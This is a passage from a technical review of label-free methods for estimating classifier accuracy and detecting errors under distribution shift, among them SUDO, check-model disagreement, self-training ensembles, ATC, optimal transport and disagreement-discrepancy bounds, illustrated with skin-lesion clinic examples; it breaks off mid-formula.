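SUDO gave graded values in the published tests, probably in part because the samples were small and perhaps also because the classifiers were simple. A logistic regression ranks lesions along a single direction in feature space. If malignant lesions vary more than benign ones, the best direction may depend on their mixture, and the two AUCs can differ even with unlimited data. This difference partly reflects the shapes of the class distributions, so it need not be zero for an even mixture.

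Intervals also differ from random mixtures because the model's score determines which cases fall in each interval. The malignant lesions in the lowest interval are the ones the model scores as most benign. The results for random mixtures don't cover this selection, and *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) treats contamination that varies from case to case as a separate problem.

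The effect could be strong in the chest X-ray study by Larrea and colleagues. In the trained version, SUDO's classifiers use the same 128 features that the model being checked combines in a weighted sum to compute its score. Each group is therefore a slice of the feature space in which SUDO's classifiers work.

As an extreme example, suppose the model's only feature is whether a lesion is dark or pale. In the source clinic's data, half the lesions are malignant, and 90% of the malignant lesions and 30% of the benign ones are dark. The model gives every dark lesion a score of 0.75 and every pale one a score of 0.125, which are the correct probabilities of malignancy at that clinic.

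For the dark lesions of a target clinic, SUDO compares two classifiers. The first is trained to separate these lesions, labelled "benign", from malignant source lesions, of which 10% are pale. It learns that pale lesions are more often malignant, which is the reverse of the pattern in the source data, so its AUC on that data is 0.20. The second is trained with the dark lesions labelled "malignant". It learns that dark lesions are more often malignant, and its AUC is 0.80. SUDO is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60, which suggests that most of these lesions are malignant. For the pale lesions, SUDO is +0.60.

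This calculation did not use the true diagnoses at the target clinic. SUDO would be −0.60 for any group of dark lesions, whether most of them were malignant or none were, so it adds no information beyond the score. The example also shows that SUDO can exceed 0.5 in absolute value when one classifier ranks lesions backwards, which might explain some of the surprisingly high published values.

### Two clinics with identical photographs

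A better method could not solve this problem with the same data. Suppose two target clinics each have 1,000 photographs, 360 of dark lesions and 640 of pale ones. Both clinics use the source clinic's model, which classifies dark lesions as malignant and pale lesions as benign.

| | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant among 360 dark lesions | 270 (75%) | 90 (25%) |
| Malignant among 640 pale lesions | 80 (12.5%) | 10 (1.6%) |
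| Errors in 1,000 predictions | 170 | 280 |

Clinic 1 has a covariate shift. It sees fewer dark lesions than the source clinic, but a dark lesion is just as likely to be malignant. Clinic 2 has a label shift. Only 10% of its lesions are malignant, but the fraction of dark lesions within each class, malignant or benign, is the same as at the source clinic.

The source data and the unlabelled target data are the same for both clinics, so confidence, SUDO and any other method that uses only these data must give the same result for each. However, the predictions for dark lesions are mostly correct at Clinic 1 and mostly wrong at Clinic 2.

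In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result for model accuracy. The target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only when the source data, the unlabelled target data and the assumptions about the shift together uniquely determine P(Y|X) in the target data.

In their proof, Garg and colleagues take two possible versions of P(Y|X) that differ for some inputs. They then construct a classifier that predicts "benign" wherever the first version gives a higher chance of malignancy than the second, and "malignant" wherever it gives a lower chance. This classifier makes more errors under the first version, but the available data are the same under both. Garg and colleagues accept that the accuracy estimator they propose in the same paper must also fail under some shifts.

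They illustrate the result with two bell-shaped classes and state that covariate shift and label shift imply different error rates for every classifier. A sign error in their calculation makes this claim slightly too strong. The two error rates are equal if, for example, the source classes are equally common and the classifier's threshold is halfway between their centres. The general proof does not depend on this example.

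Assuming covariate shift makes the target error rate easy to estimate. Each source photograph gets a weight equal to the frequency of its features in the target data divided by their frequency in the source data. Dark lesions get a weight of 0.36/0.60 = 0.6 and pale ones 0.64/0.40 = 1.6. In the source data, 15% of all lesions are dark and benign and 5% are pale and malignant, so the estimated error rate is 0.6 × 15% + 1.6 × 5% = 17%, which is correct for Clinic 1.

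Under label shift, the weights depend on the class instead. The 36% share of dark lesions implies that 10% of the target lesions are malignant, so malignant lesions get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and benign ones 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The estimated error rate is 1.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 28%, which is correct for Clinic 2. Each calculation is wrong for the other clinic, and nothing in the photographs shows which one to use.

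Diagnoses do show the difference between the clinics, since a pathologist who examined 20 randomly chosen dark lesions from each would expect to find about 15 malignant ones at Clinic 1 and about five at Clinic 2.

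## Can a second model catch individual errors by disagreeing with the first?

Confidence and SUDO cannot distinguish between two photographs with the same score, but a second classifier, called a check model, may label one benign and the other malignant. Researchers run the check model on the same unlabelled target data as the deployed model and flag every case where the two predictions differ.

Suppose the deployed model misclassifies 200 of 1,000 lesions, the check model misclassifies 100, and both are wrong on 20. With two classes, the models disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens for 180 + 80 = 260 lesions. The flags therefore catch 180 of the 200 errors and raise 80 false alarms. The main studies of check models summarize such results with the F1 score:

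F1 = 2 × errors caught / (cases flagged + errors)

F1 is 1 when the flags match the errors exactly, and here it is 360/460, or 0.78. If both models are wrong on 80 lesions instead of 20, the flags catch only 120 errors, and F1 falls to 0.71.

### Proxy Risk

A check model trained in the usual way on the same source data would probably repeat many of the deployed model's mistakes. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, therefore adapt the check model to the target data. The first part of their network, the encoder, turns each image into a set of features, and the second part predicts the label from those features. They train both parts to minimize

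(error on source data) + α × d

where d measures how much the features of source images differ in distribution from those of target images, and α is a weight. A low value means that the network classifies source images well and that target images look like source images to its second part.

Many networks can reach a low value. Chuang and colleagues search among these for the one that disagrees most often with the deployed model on the target data, and they call its disagreement rate the Proxy Risk. In practice, they first train a check model normally, then train it further to disagree more, with a penalty if the value rises.

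The deployed model can be wrong only where it disagrees with the best check model or where that check model is wrong too. This gives the bound

target error ≤ Proxy Risk + target error of the best check model

For example, if the Proxy Risk is 41% and the best check model has a 5% error rate, the deployed model's error rate is at most 46%. However, nobody can verify the 5% without target labels.

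Matching the features can go wrong when the class proportions differ. If half of the source lesions are malignant and the match is perfect, a check model that is accurate on the source data will label about half of the target lesions malignant. If only 10% of the target lesions are malignant, at least 40% of its predictions there are wrong. A very flexible encoder can also match the wrong classes with each other. In a toy example by Chuang and colleagues, such an encoder brings the training objective to zero while every target prediction is wrong.

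To detect individual errors, they flag the cases where the most disagreeing check model contradicts the deployed one. F1 was between 0.91 and 0.99 on four tasks with digits and office objects, but they didn't test confidence for this purpose. They did compare the two for estimating overall accuracy. The average error was 0.073 on digits, compared with 0.406 for a method based on confidence, and 0.034 compared with 0.106 on objects. (Later methods also train critics to disagree, mainly to estimate accuracy on a whole dataset.)

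### Self-training ensembles

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, use several check models and retrain them on the cases they flag:

1. Train a group of check models using the labelled source data.
2. Run them on every target case and take the majority vote.
3. Flag each case where the majority differs from the deployed model.
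4. Give each flagged case the majority's answer as a pseudo-label.
5. Train the check models again on the source data and the flagged cases, with a weight of only 0.1 on the flagged cases.
6. Go back to step 2.

Most experiments used five rounds, usually with five check models. The cases flagged in the last round are the suspected errors, and the share of cases left unflagged estimates the deployed model's accuracy.

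Two versions of the method were tested. The random-start version trains each check model from different starting weights, so it uses the target data only through the pseudo-labels. The matched version also makes source and target features similar, as Proxy Risk does, and its check models are snapshots of one network taken after successive passes through the data.

Here is one round on six invented photographs, with five check models and three classes:

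| Photo | True class | Deployed model | Check models' votes | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mole | mole | 5 mole | no |
| 2 | melanoma | mole | 4 melanoma, 1 mole | yes |
| 3 | melanoma | mole | 3 mole, 2 melanoma | no |
| 4 | keratosis | melanoma | 3 mole, 1 keratosis, 1 melanoma | yes |
| 5 | keratosis | keratosis | 3 melanoma, 2 keratosis | yes |
| 6 | melanoma | mole | 5 mole | no |

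The deployed model is wrong on photos 2, 3, 4 and 6. The flags catch photos 2 and 4 and raise a false alarm on photo 5, so F1 is 4/7, or 0.57. The flag on photo 4 is right even though its pseudo-label, "mole", is wrong.

The check models then train on photo 2 with the label "melanoma". If photo 3 looks similar, one more check model may now vote for melanoma, which is enough to flag it. Photo 5 probably stays flagged, because its wrong pseudo-label reinforces the mistake. Photo 6 remains undetected because no check model disagrees with the first model's prediction. The second round would then flag four of the six photographs and estimate the accuracy at 2/6, which is correct. But one of the four flags is false and one error is still unflagged, so an accurate estimate for the whole dataset doesn't show that the individual flags are correct.

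### Three conditions and a guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove that the method works if the check models meet three conditions in every round:

- They are usually right where the deployed model is right. The chance that a random check model errs on such a case is ν, which should be small.
- They keep disagreeing with the deployed model on flagged cases. The chance that a random check model agrees with it there is γ, which should also be small.
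- On errors not yet flagged, they are either reliably right or divided. Where they are not reliably right, the chance that two random check models disagree is σ², which should be large.

The theorem covers a version that flags a case when the share of check models agreeing with the deployed model is below a threshold τ. If e is the deployed model's error rate, then

wrongly flagged cases + missed errors ≤ ν/(1 − τ) × (correct predictions) + ε × (errors)

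ε = (γ/τ) × [1 + (ν/(1 − τ)) × (1 − e)/e] / (σ²/4 − δ + γ/τ)

Here δ is any number between 0 and σ²/4, and the method needs at most 1/δ rounds, rounded up. A smaller δ tightens the bound but may require more rounds.

The theorem also requires τ to be greater than √(1 − ¾σ²), which makes the guarantee weak in practice. Chen and colleagues measured the three quantities on six tasks. In one, the source data were plain handwritten digits (MNIST) and the target data were digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M). With ν = 3.15% and σ² = 26.5%, τ has to be above 0.895, and the bound then allows false alarms on about 30% of the correct predictions. On two of the six tasks, the bound on false alarms exceeds the number of correct predictions, so the theorem gives no guarantee about false alarms there.

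The method did far better than these bounds. On the coloured digits, it estimated an accuracy of 27.5%, when the true value was 27.2%. Retraining on flagged cases brought the estimate closer to the truth on four of the six tasks and moved it slightly further away on the other two.

The number of classes also matters. The experiments use a majority vote instead of the strict threshold. When the only classes are benign and malignant, a check model that disagrees with a wrong prediction must be right, so even diverse check models can expose an error only if most of them predict the correct class. With many classes, they can also expose an error by predicting a different wrong class, as happened with photo 4.

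### Results on 59 tasks

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 12 pairs of digit collections, six pairs of office-object collections (Office-31), 19 kinds of distortion applied to CIFAR-10 (CIFAR10-C), ten sets of wildlife photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam) and 12 pairs of Amazon product categories. Trust Score, one of the baselines, compares a case's distance from training examples of the predicted class with its distance from those of the nearest other class. The table gives the average F1 for detecting errors when the deployed model is a standard network:

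| Method | Digits | Office-31 | CIFAR10-C | iWildCam | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.467 | 0.281 | 0.505 | 0.692 | 0.420 |
| Trust Score | 0.496 | 0.401 | 0.494 | 0.717 | 0.414 |
| Proxy Risk | 0.844 | 0.605 | 0.850 | 0.755 | 0.417 |
| Self-training, random starts | 0.698 | 0.715 | 0.654 | 0.792 | 0.384 |
| Self-training, matched features | 0.881 | 0.767 | 0.872 | 0.796 | 0.426 |

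The matched version has the highest score in every column, but its lead over confidence on the reviews is 0.006, much less than the variation between product categories. When the deployed model had a different architecture, however, the matched version scored 0.440 on the reviews, while confidence scored 0.218.

The next table gives the average absolute error of the accuracy estimates for the same deployed models. The first row uses the mean confidence of the deployed model, and the second uses the mean confidence of an ensemble of ten networks.

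| Method | Digits | Office-31 | CIFAR10-C | iWildCam | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.404 | 0.054 | 0.353 | 0.388 | 0.290 |
| Mean confidence of an ensemble | 0.337 | 0.080 | 0.237 | 0.177 | 0.229 |
| Proxy Risk | 0.085 | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.119 | 0.021 |
| Self-training, random starts | 0.164 | 0.051 | 0.149 | 0.015 | 0.065 |
| Self-training, matched features | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.035 | 0.018 |

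The wildlife sets contain a different mix of species from the training data, which makes features harder to match. This probably explains why the random-start version gave the best estimates on those sets.

### Was the comparison fair to confidence?

F1 depends on the threshold as well as the ranking. Chen and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equalled the model's error rate on source data. An overconfident model will then have too few target cases below the threshold.

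Suppose a model misclassifies 300 of 1,000 target photographs, but only 100 photographs fall below the source threshold, of which 80 are errors. Flagging those 100 gives an F1 of 160/400, or 0.40. If one instead uses the same confidence scores to flag the 300 least confident photographs, and 200 of them are errors, F1 is 400/600, or 0.67.

The wildlife results suggest that this happened. A trivial rule that flags every prediction has an F1 of 2e/(1 + e), where e is the error rate. Chen and colleagues list the deployed model's accuracy for three of the ten wildlife sets, which makes it possible to compare this rule with the matched version:

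| Wildlife set | Deployed model's accuracy | F1, flagging everything | F1, matched version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.4% | 0.698 | 0.787 |
| 2 | 46.9% | 0.694 | 0.800 |
| 9 | 34.0% | 0.795 | 0.787 |

On the last set, flagging every case beats the ensemble. Softmax confidence averaged 0.692 across all ten sets, which is lower than the score for flagging every case on any of these three. Raising its threshold would therefore probably have improved its F1, even if that meant flagging every case.

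A fairer test would flag the same number of cases with each method, which requires no target labels, or compare their failure AUROC. Chen and colleagues report neither, so it is unclear how much better disagreement ranks individual errors.

Confidence comes from a model trained only on source data, while the matched check models also train on the target images. This adaptation seems to account for much of their advantage on digits. When Chen and colleagues removed the search for maximum disagreement from Proxy Risk, its F1 fell only from 0.844 to 0.812. That left a single adapted model, with no ensemble or self-training, which still did nearly as well as the full method (0.881) and far better than confidence (0.467).

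Sometimes the check models are so much more accurate than the deployed model that they should replace it. On the coloured digits, the deployed model was right 27% of the time and the check models' majority vote was right 94% of the time. A clinic in this position should use the majority vote for its diagnoses, and would then need a way to find the 6% of cases that the vote gets wrong. The wildlife results are more relevant to error detection, because the check models were less accurate than the deployed model on all three sets in the table.

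### When both models make the same mistake

If both models give the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to flag. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. With error rates of 20% and 10%, the models share 2% of cases as errors when ρ is 0, and 8% when ρ is 0.5. These are the 20 and 80 shared errors per 1,000 lesions in the first example, so the higher correlation cuts the share of errors caught from 90% to 60%.

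Shared errors can also hide behind a correct accuracy estimate. For two classes, Chen and colleagues prove that

accuracy − agreement rate = (check model's error rate) − 2 × (share of cases where both are wrong)

If both models have a 20% error rate and half of their errors are the same, the right-hand side is 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 0. The agreement rate is then 80%, equal to the deployed model's accuracy, but disagreement flags only half of that model's errors, and half of the flags are false alarms.

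Retraining doesn't help when every check model makes the same error as the deployed model, because the misclassified case never gets a pseudo-label that contradicts the deployed model's prediction. For instance, a learned association between rulers and cancer could persist through every round.

### Newer tests of disagreement against confidence

Recent tests outside language models seem to use simpler forms of disagreement, without check models adapted to the target data. In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members and compared scores by how many of the ensemble's errors they would send to a reviewer who can check 10% of cases. In all 40 settings, the share of errors caught was 13 to 65 percentage points lower with disagreement among the members than with the entropy of their average prediction.

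This is because the entropy of the average already includes the disagreement:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement

If three ensemble members all give a lesion a 0.5 chance of malignancy, their disagreement is zero, although the prediction is as uncertain as it can be. If they give another lesion 0.99, 0.99 and 0.70, their disagreement is 0.10, so a reviewer who relies on disagreement would see this much safer prediction first. Bernardino and Aparicio simulated their ensemble members instead of training real models. The simulated members all had the same kind of information, whereas an adapted check model may have learned something that the deployed model hasn't.

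Confidence also limits how much two scores can disagree. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?*, a 2026 study of a model that scores two images of each patient, points out that the gap between the scores can be at most 1 − 2m, where m is the distance of their average from 0.5. For example, an average of 0.9 allows a gap of at most 0.2. Because a large gap is possible only when confidence is low, a useful test of disagreement has to compare patients with similar average scores.

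*Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) includes such a test on machine bearings under operating conditions not in the training data. It compares the votes of a random forest, a boosted-tree model and a logistic regression. Even among the 1,612 low-entropy predictions on which all three agreed, 28.2% were wrong. The paper concludes that vote disagreement may add little once a statistical model accounts for entropy, which already reflects differences between the classifiers.

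*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes a monitor for a program that detects bleeding in the brain. Five networks with different architectures perform the same task, and the monitor recommends that the radiologist have more, similar or less confidence in the program's answer depending on how many networks agree with it. The monitor needs only the program's yes-or-no answers, so a hospital could use it where no confidence score is available. But because only two answers are possible, networks that are wrong about the same scan give the same wrong answer, so the monitor can miss any error that most of the five share.

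A second language model can improve error detection a lot when it is more accurate than the first. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable one small open model's answer was according to another. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. On trivia questions without a supporting text, entropy was slightly better (0.78 against 0.75). For one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy on trivia, the second model's signal was worse than chance (0.42), while entropy reached 0.85. On mathematical word problems, having the second model solve the problem itself and comparing the answers worked much better (0.90 against 0.62), but some of these second models were right 90% of the time and the first only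 37%.

Language models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Choosing a check model from a different developer may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs from 15 open models, using classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share depended more on the models' individual error rates than on the correlation.

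## Can accuracy on a whole unlabelled dataset be estimated?

A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know how accurate it is on the hospital's own patients. Self-training ensembles can estimate this, but they require training several check models. Other methods use only the deployed model's outputs or train one simple extra classifier. These other methods estimate the error rate for the whole dataset, so even an exactly correct estimate doesn't show which predictions are wrong.

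### Three estimates from confidence

The simplest method, average confidence, estimates accuracy as the mean of the maximum softmax probability over the target data. The estimate is correct if the model is still well calibrated on that data.

Difference of confidences starts from the known error rate on source data and adds the drop in confidence:

estimated error = source error + (mean confidence on source data − mean confidence on target data)

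If the model is overconfident by the same amount on both datasets, the overconfidence cancels out.

Garg and colleagues proposed a third estimate, average thresholded confidence (ATC). They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the source error rate. The share of target cases below the same threshold is the estimated target error.

Suppose a skin-lesion classifier has a 10% error rate and a mean confidence of 0.92 on source data, and its confidence is below 0.82 on 10% of source photographs. It gives a clinic's ten new photographs malignancy scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.90. Its mean confidence on these photographs is 0.89, and its confidence is below 0.82 on two of them.

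| Method | Calculation | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 1 − 0.89 | 11% |
| Difference of confidences | 10% + (0.92 − 0.89) | 13% |
| ATC | 2 of 10 below the threshold | 20% |

ATC only requires the number of low-confidence cases to match the number of errors, so the two photographs below the threshold need not be the misclassified ones.

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in one simplified setting. A classifier relies on both a genuine sign of cancer and a misleading one, such as a ruler beside the lesion, and only the association between rulers and cancer changes. Errors and low-confidence cases then occur only among lesions where the ruler suggests the wrong class, so their numbers rise and fall together. But ATC can overestimate accuracy if the genuine sign becomes less pronounced.

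In the experiments, ATC was usually much more accurate than average confidence. On natural shifts of ImageNet, its estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. Both did much worse when the target data contained new kinds of the same classes, such as breeds of dog absent from the training data. On one such dataset, Nonliving-26, the average error was 18 points for ATC and 30 for average confidence.

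### When the predicted class proportions drift

Suppose five of the ten lesions are malignant, the same proportion as in the source data. The classifier calls only one malignant, so it must have missed at least four. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) calls this gap between the predicted and true class proportions pseudo-label shift. Here the gap is 40 percentage points, so the error rate is at least 40%.

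Average confidence does not account for this gap. It measures how far each output is from the label the model chose, and any other label would be further away. Lu and colleagues show that it therefore gives the lowest error estimate of any possible assignment of labels. In their tests on distorted CIFAR images, average confidence was further from the true accuracy when the pseudo-label shift was larger.

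Their alternative, confidence optimal transport (COT), assumes that the target data have the same class proportions as the source data:

1. Take as many labels as there are target cases, in the source proportions. For the ten photographs, this means five "benign" and five "malignant" labels.
2. Give each case one label. The cost is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to that label.
3. Choose the assignment with the lowest total cost. The average cost is the estimated error rate.

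The five photographs with the highest scores get the "malignant" labels, at costs of 0.10, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The other five get "benign" labels, at a combined cost of 0.25. The total is 3.60 across ten photographs, so the estimated error rate is 36%, close to the true rate of 40%.

A variant called COTT counts the costs above a threshold instead of averaging them. As with ATC, researchers choose the threshold so that the estimate is correct on source data. In the example, any threshold between 0.10 and 0.70 gives four cases out of ten, or 40%.

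If the class proportions really are the same, COT's estimate is always at least half the pseudo-label shift. The share of cases that must get a label the model did not choose is at least as large as the shift. Such a label has a probability of at most 0.5, so each of these cases counts for at least 0.5 in COT's average.

Now suppose that only one of the ten lesions is malignant, and the classifier is right about all of them. The scores and the source proportions are the same as before, so COT still estimates a 36% error rate. Average confidence estimates 11%, which is much closer to the true rate of zero. COT's assumption that class proportions stay the same is therefore a serious weakness in medicine, where the frequency of a disease differs greatly between clinics.

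The next table gives the average error, in percentage points, that Lu and colleagues measured for each estimate. The ATC column uses entropy as the confidence score.

| Target data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial distortions | 9.1 | 8.5 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.5 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
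| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object | 31.4 | 30.5 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides | 9.4 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

COTT is the best of the five in every row except the last. It overestimated the error on the online comments, where the class proportions differ. On the tissue slides, the disagreement rate between two networks trained in the same way had an average error of 5.2 points, slightly better than COTT.

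The advantage was much larger in a recent test on radar data. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used recordings of the sea off Yantai, China, made over three days in November 2022. The detectors had to distinguish targets such as buoys and cargo ships from wave echoes, which change with the weather. The researchers trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and estimated each one's error rate on the 70 other recordings. Their two methods, POT and TPOT, use the same formulas as COT and COTT.

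| Classes | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC | POT | TPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 27.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 38.3 | 35.1 | 31.4 | 9.5 | 6.2 |

These are again average errors in percentage points, but the researchers grouped the results by the detector's true error rate and weighted every group equally. This gives more influence to the recordings on which a detector failed badly, where the confidence methods greatly overestimated accuracy. The setting also suits optimal transport. Zang and colleagues assume that the waves change while the class proportions stay about the same, which is plausible when a radar tracks the same buoys for three days, but a hospital cannot count on it.

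Other methods reweight the labelled source data, as in the calculations for the two clinics with identical photographs. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) chooses weights that make selected statistics match the target data while changing the source distribution as little as possible. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most work on estimating performance without labels makes strong assumptions about where a change originates. It addresses cases where the patient population and data quality change together.

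### Combining confidence with variety

A model that suddenly gives nearly every image the same label has probably stopped working, however confident it is. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) therefore combine confidence with dispersity, which measures how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. Their preferred score is the nuclear norm. To compute it, they arrange the model's probabilities in a table with one row per case and one column per class, add up the table's singular values (which measure how much it varies in different directions) and rescale the sum so that it cannot exceed 1.

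Suppose a two-class model predicts four cases:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, two cases in each class | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Certain, all four in one class | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 50% for each class in every case | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Average confidence does not distinguish the first two rows, but the nuclear norm does.

Deng and colleagues measured how well a straight line fits the relationship between each score and a model's true accuracy on many shifted datasets. The average R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.98 for the nuclear norm, 0.97 for COT, 0.89 for ATC and 0.86 for average confidence. ATC was slightly better than the nuclear norm on images with simulated changes in focus, lighting and fog (0.985 against 0.975).

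They also used the scores to rank different models on the same target data. For 45 tumour classifiers on Camelyon17, Spearman's correlation with the true ranking was 0.77 for the nuclear norm and 0.11 for ATC. The nuclear norm takes much less computation than AURCC because it doesn't require training any classifiers, but Larrea and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

Like COT, dispersity is unreliable when some classes are rare. In ImageNet tests, the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one. Many medical datasets are more unbalanced than that. In the same tests, average confidence and difference of confidences still followed accuracy closely despite the imbalance.

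Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) use pseudo-labels to estimate accuracy in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*. Like Siahkali and colleagues, they replace the labels of uncertain predictions with random ones. They then calculate how much one training step on these labels would change the network's last layer, expecting a larger change when the model is less accurate. This assumes that most errors have low confidence, so many confident errors could make the model look more accurate than it is.

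Converting this score or the nuclear norm into an estimated accuracy percentage requires labelled datasets with similar shifts, such as artificially distorted source images.

### A bound from the worst plausible critic

An estimate that is accurate on average may still be far too optimistic for one hospital. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead calculate an upper limit on the error rate. (Garg also led the work on ATC.) They define the disagreement discrepancy of two classifiers as

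Δ = (disagreement rate on target data) − (disagreement rate on source data)

If the second classifier were always right, every disagreement with it would be an error of the deployed model, and the target error would equal the source error plus Δ. No such classifier is available, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic to make Δ as large as possible, by agreeing with the deployed model on source data and disagreeing with it on target data. The critic is a linear classifier that uses the deployed model's stored features or its logits. If even this critic cannot disagree much on the target data without also disagreeing on the source data, the deployed model's target error is probably low.

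With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the bound is

target error ≤ source error + Δ + √((n_S + 4n_T) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_S × n_T))

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of held-out source and target examples, and Δ is the critic's discrepancy on them. The last term allows for random variation between samples. With δ = 0.01, it adds 11 percentage points when there are 1,000 examples of each kind and 34 points when there are 100, so the bound is of little use to a clinic with few images.

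The two clinics with identical photographs show how a bound differs from an estimate. The model classified dark lesions as malignant and pale ones as benign, with a 20% error rate at the source clinic. Pale lesions made up 40% of the photographs at the source clinic and 64% at each target clinic. The critic that maximises Δ therefore disagrees with the model on all the pale lesions, which gives Δ = 0.64 − 0.40 = 0.24. Without the sampling term, the bound on target error is 20% + 24% = 44%. The true error rates were 17% at Clinic 1 and 28% at Clinic 2, so the bound holds at both but is far above either rate.

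The bound depends on the assumption that the true labels do not produce a larger discrepancy than the critic does. At a third clinic with the same photographs, all the dark lesions could be benign and all the pale ones malignant. The error rate would then be 100%, and the bound would fail. Rosenfeld and Garg consider such cases unlikely because the true labels are not chosen to make a particular model fail. They acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound. The evidence for the assumption is therefore how often the bound has held in practice.

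They tested this on 11 collections of images, including tissue slides and satellite photographs. The table excludes models trained with domain-adversarial methods:

| Method | Cases where the true error did not exceed the estimate | Average gap between estimate and truth |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% | 10.9 points |
| ATC | 29% | 6.7 points |
| COT | 26% | 7.0 points |
| Critic using features | 100% | 28.1 points |
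| Critic using logits | 99% | 14.9 points |
| Critic using logits, no sampling term | 76% | 8.9 points |

The first three methods give estimates rather than bounds, so the true error should exceed them about half the time. It exceeded them in 71% to 90% of cases, so they were usually too optimistic. Rosenfeld and Garg also made these estimates more cautious, using the other datasets to decide by how much. The adjusted estimates still fell short of the intended reliability, and their average gaps became larger than the critic's.

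Of the two versions of the critic, the one with access to all the features has more ways to disagree, so its bound is safer but often too loose to act on. With an average gap of 28 points, the bound could be 38% for a model whose error rate is 10%.

Domain-adversarial methods make the features of source and target images similar, as Proxy Risk does. This makes it hard to find a critic that agrees with the model on one dataset and disagrees on the other, because such a critic has to tell the two datasets apart. The discrepancy can then be small even if many predictions are wrong. For these models, the bound from logits held in only 75% of cases, while the looser bound from features always held.

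### Tightening the bound

Some target images look just like source images. The critic has to agree with the deployed model on the source images and disagree on the similar target images, which makes training unstable. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) argue that this makes the critic needlessly pessimistic. They first train a classifier to distinguish source images from target images. When they train the critic to disagree, they weight each target image by the classifier's probability that it comes from the target data, so images that could easily have come from the source data count less.

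With logits, this reduced the average gap from 15.3 to 11.9 points, again excluding domain-adversarial models. But the bound held in 93% of cases instead of 99%, although the chosen δ allowed it to fail in only 1%. Mishra and Liu suspect that their method sometimes overestimates how much the two datasets overlap.

They also assume that, where the datasets overlap, the model makes no more errors on target data than on source data. Dark and pale lesions are both common at every clinic, so the overlap includes all the photographs. In the idealized version of the method, which ignores disagreement within the overlap, the discrepancy is zero and the bound falls from 44% to the source error of 20%. This is a better bound for Clinic 1, but it is below the true error rate at Clinic 2, where the assumption about the overlap is false.

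Researchers train the critic by minimizing a smooth loss function, because a count of disagreements is hard to maximize by small adjustments. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that when there are more than two classes, minimizing either of two earlier losses, including Rosenfeld and Garg's, may not maximize the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a fully flexible critic. The bound would then be too low.

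Suppose the deployed model predicts melanoma for a certain kind of image, and such images are 80% as common in the source data as in the target data. The critic should disagree on these images, because doing so adds more disagreement on the target data than on the source data. With three classes, however, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss is lowest when the critic gives melanoma a probability of 35% and the other two classes 32.5% each, so the critic still predicts melanoma and agrees with the deployed model.

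Marchant and colleagues propose replacing the disagreement part of the loss with

−ln(1 − p)

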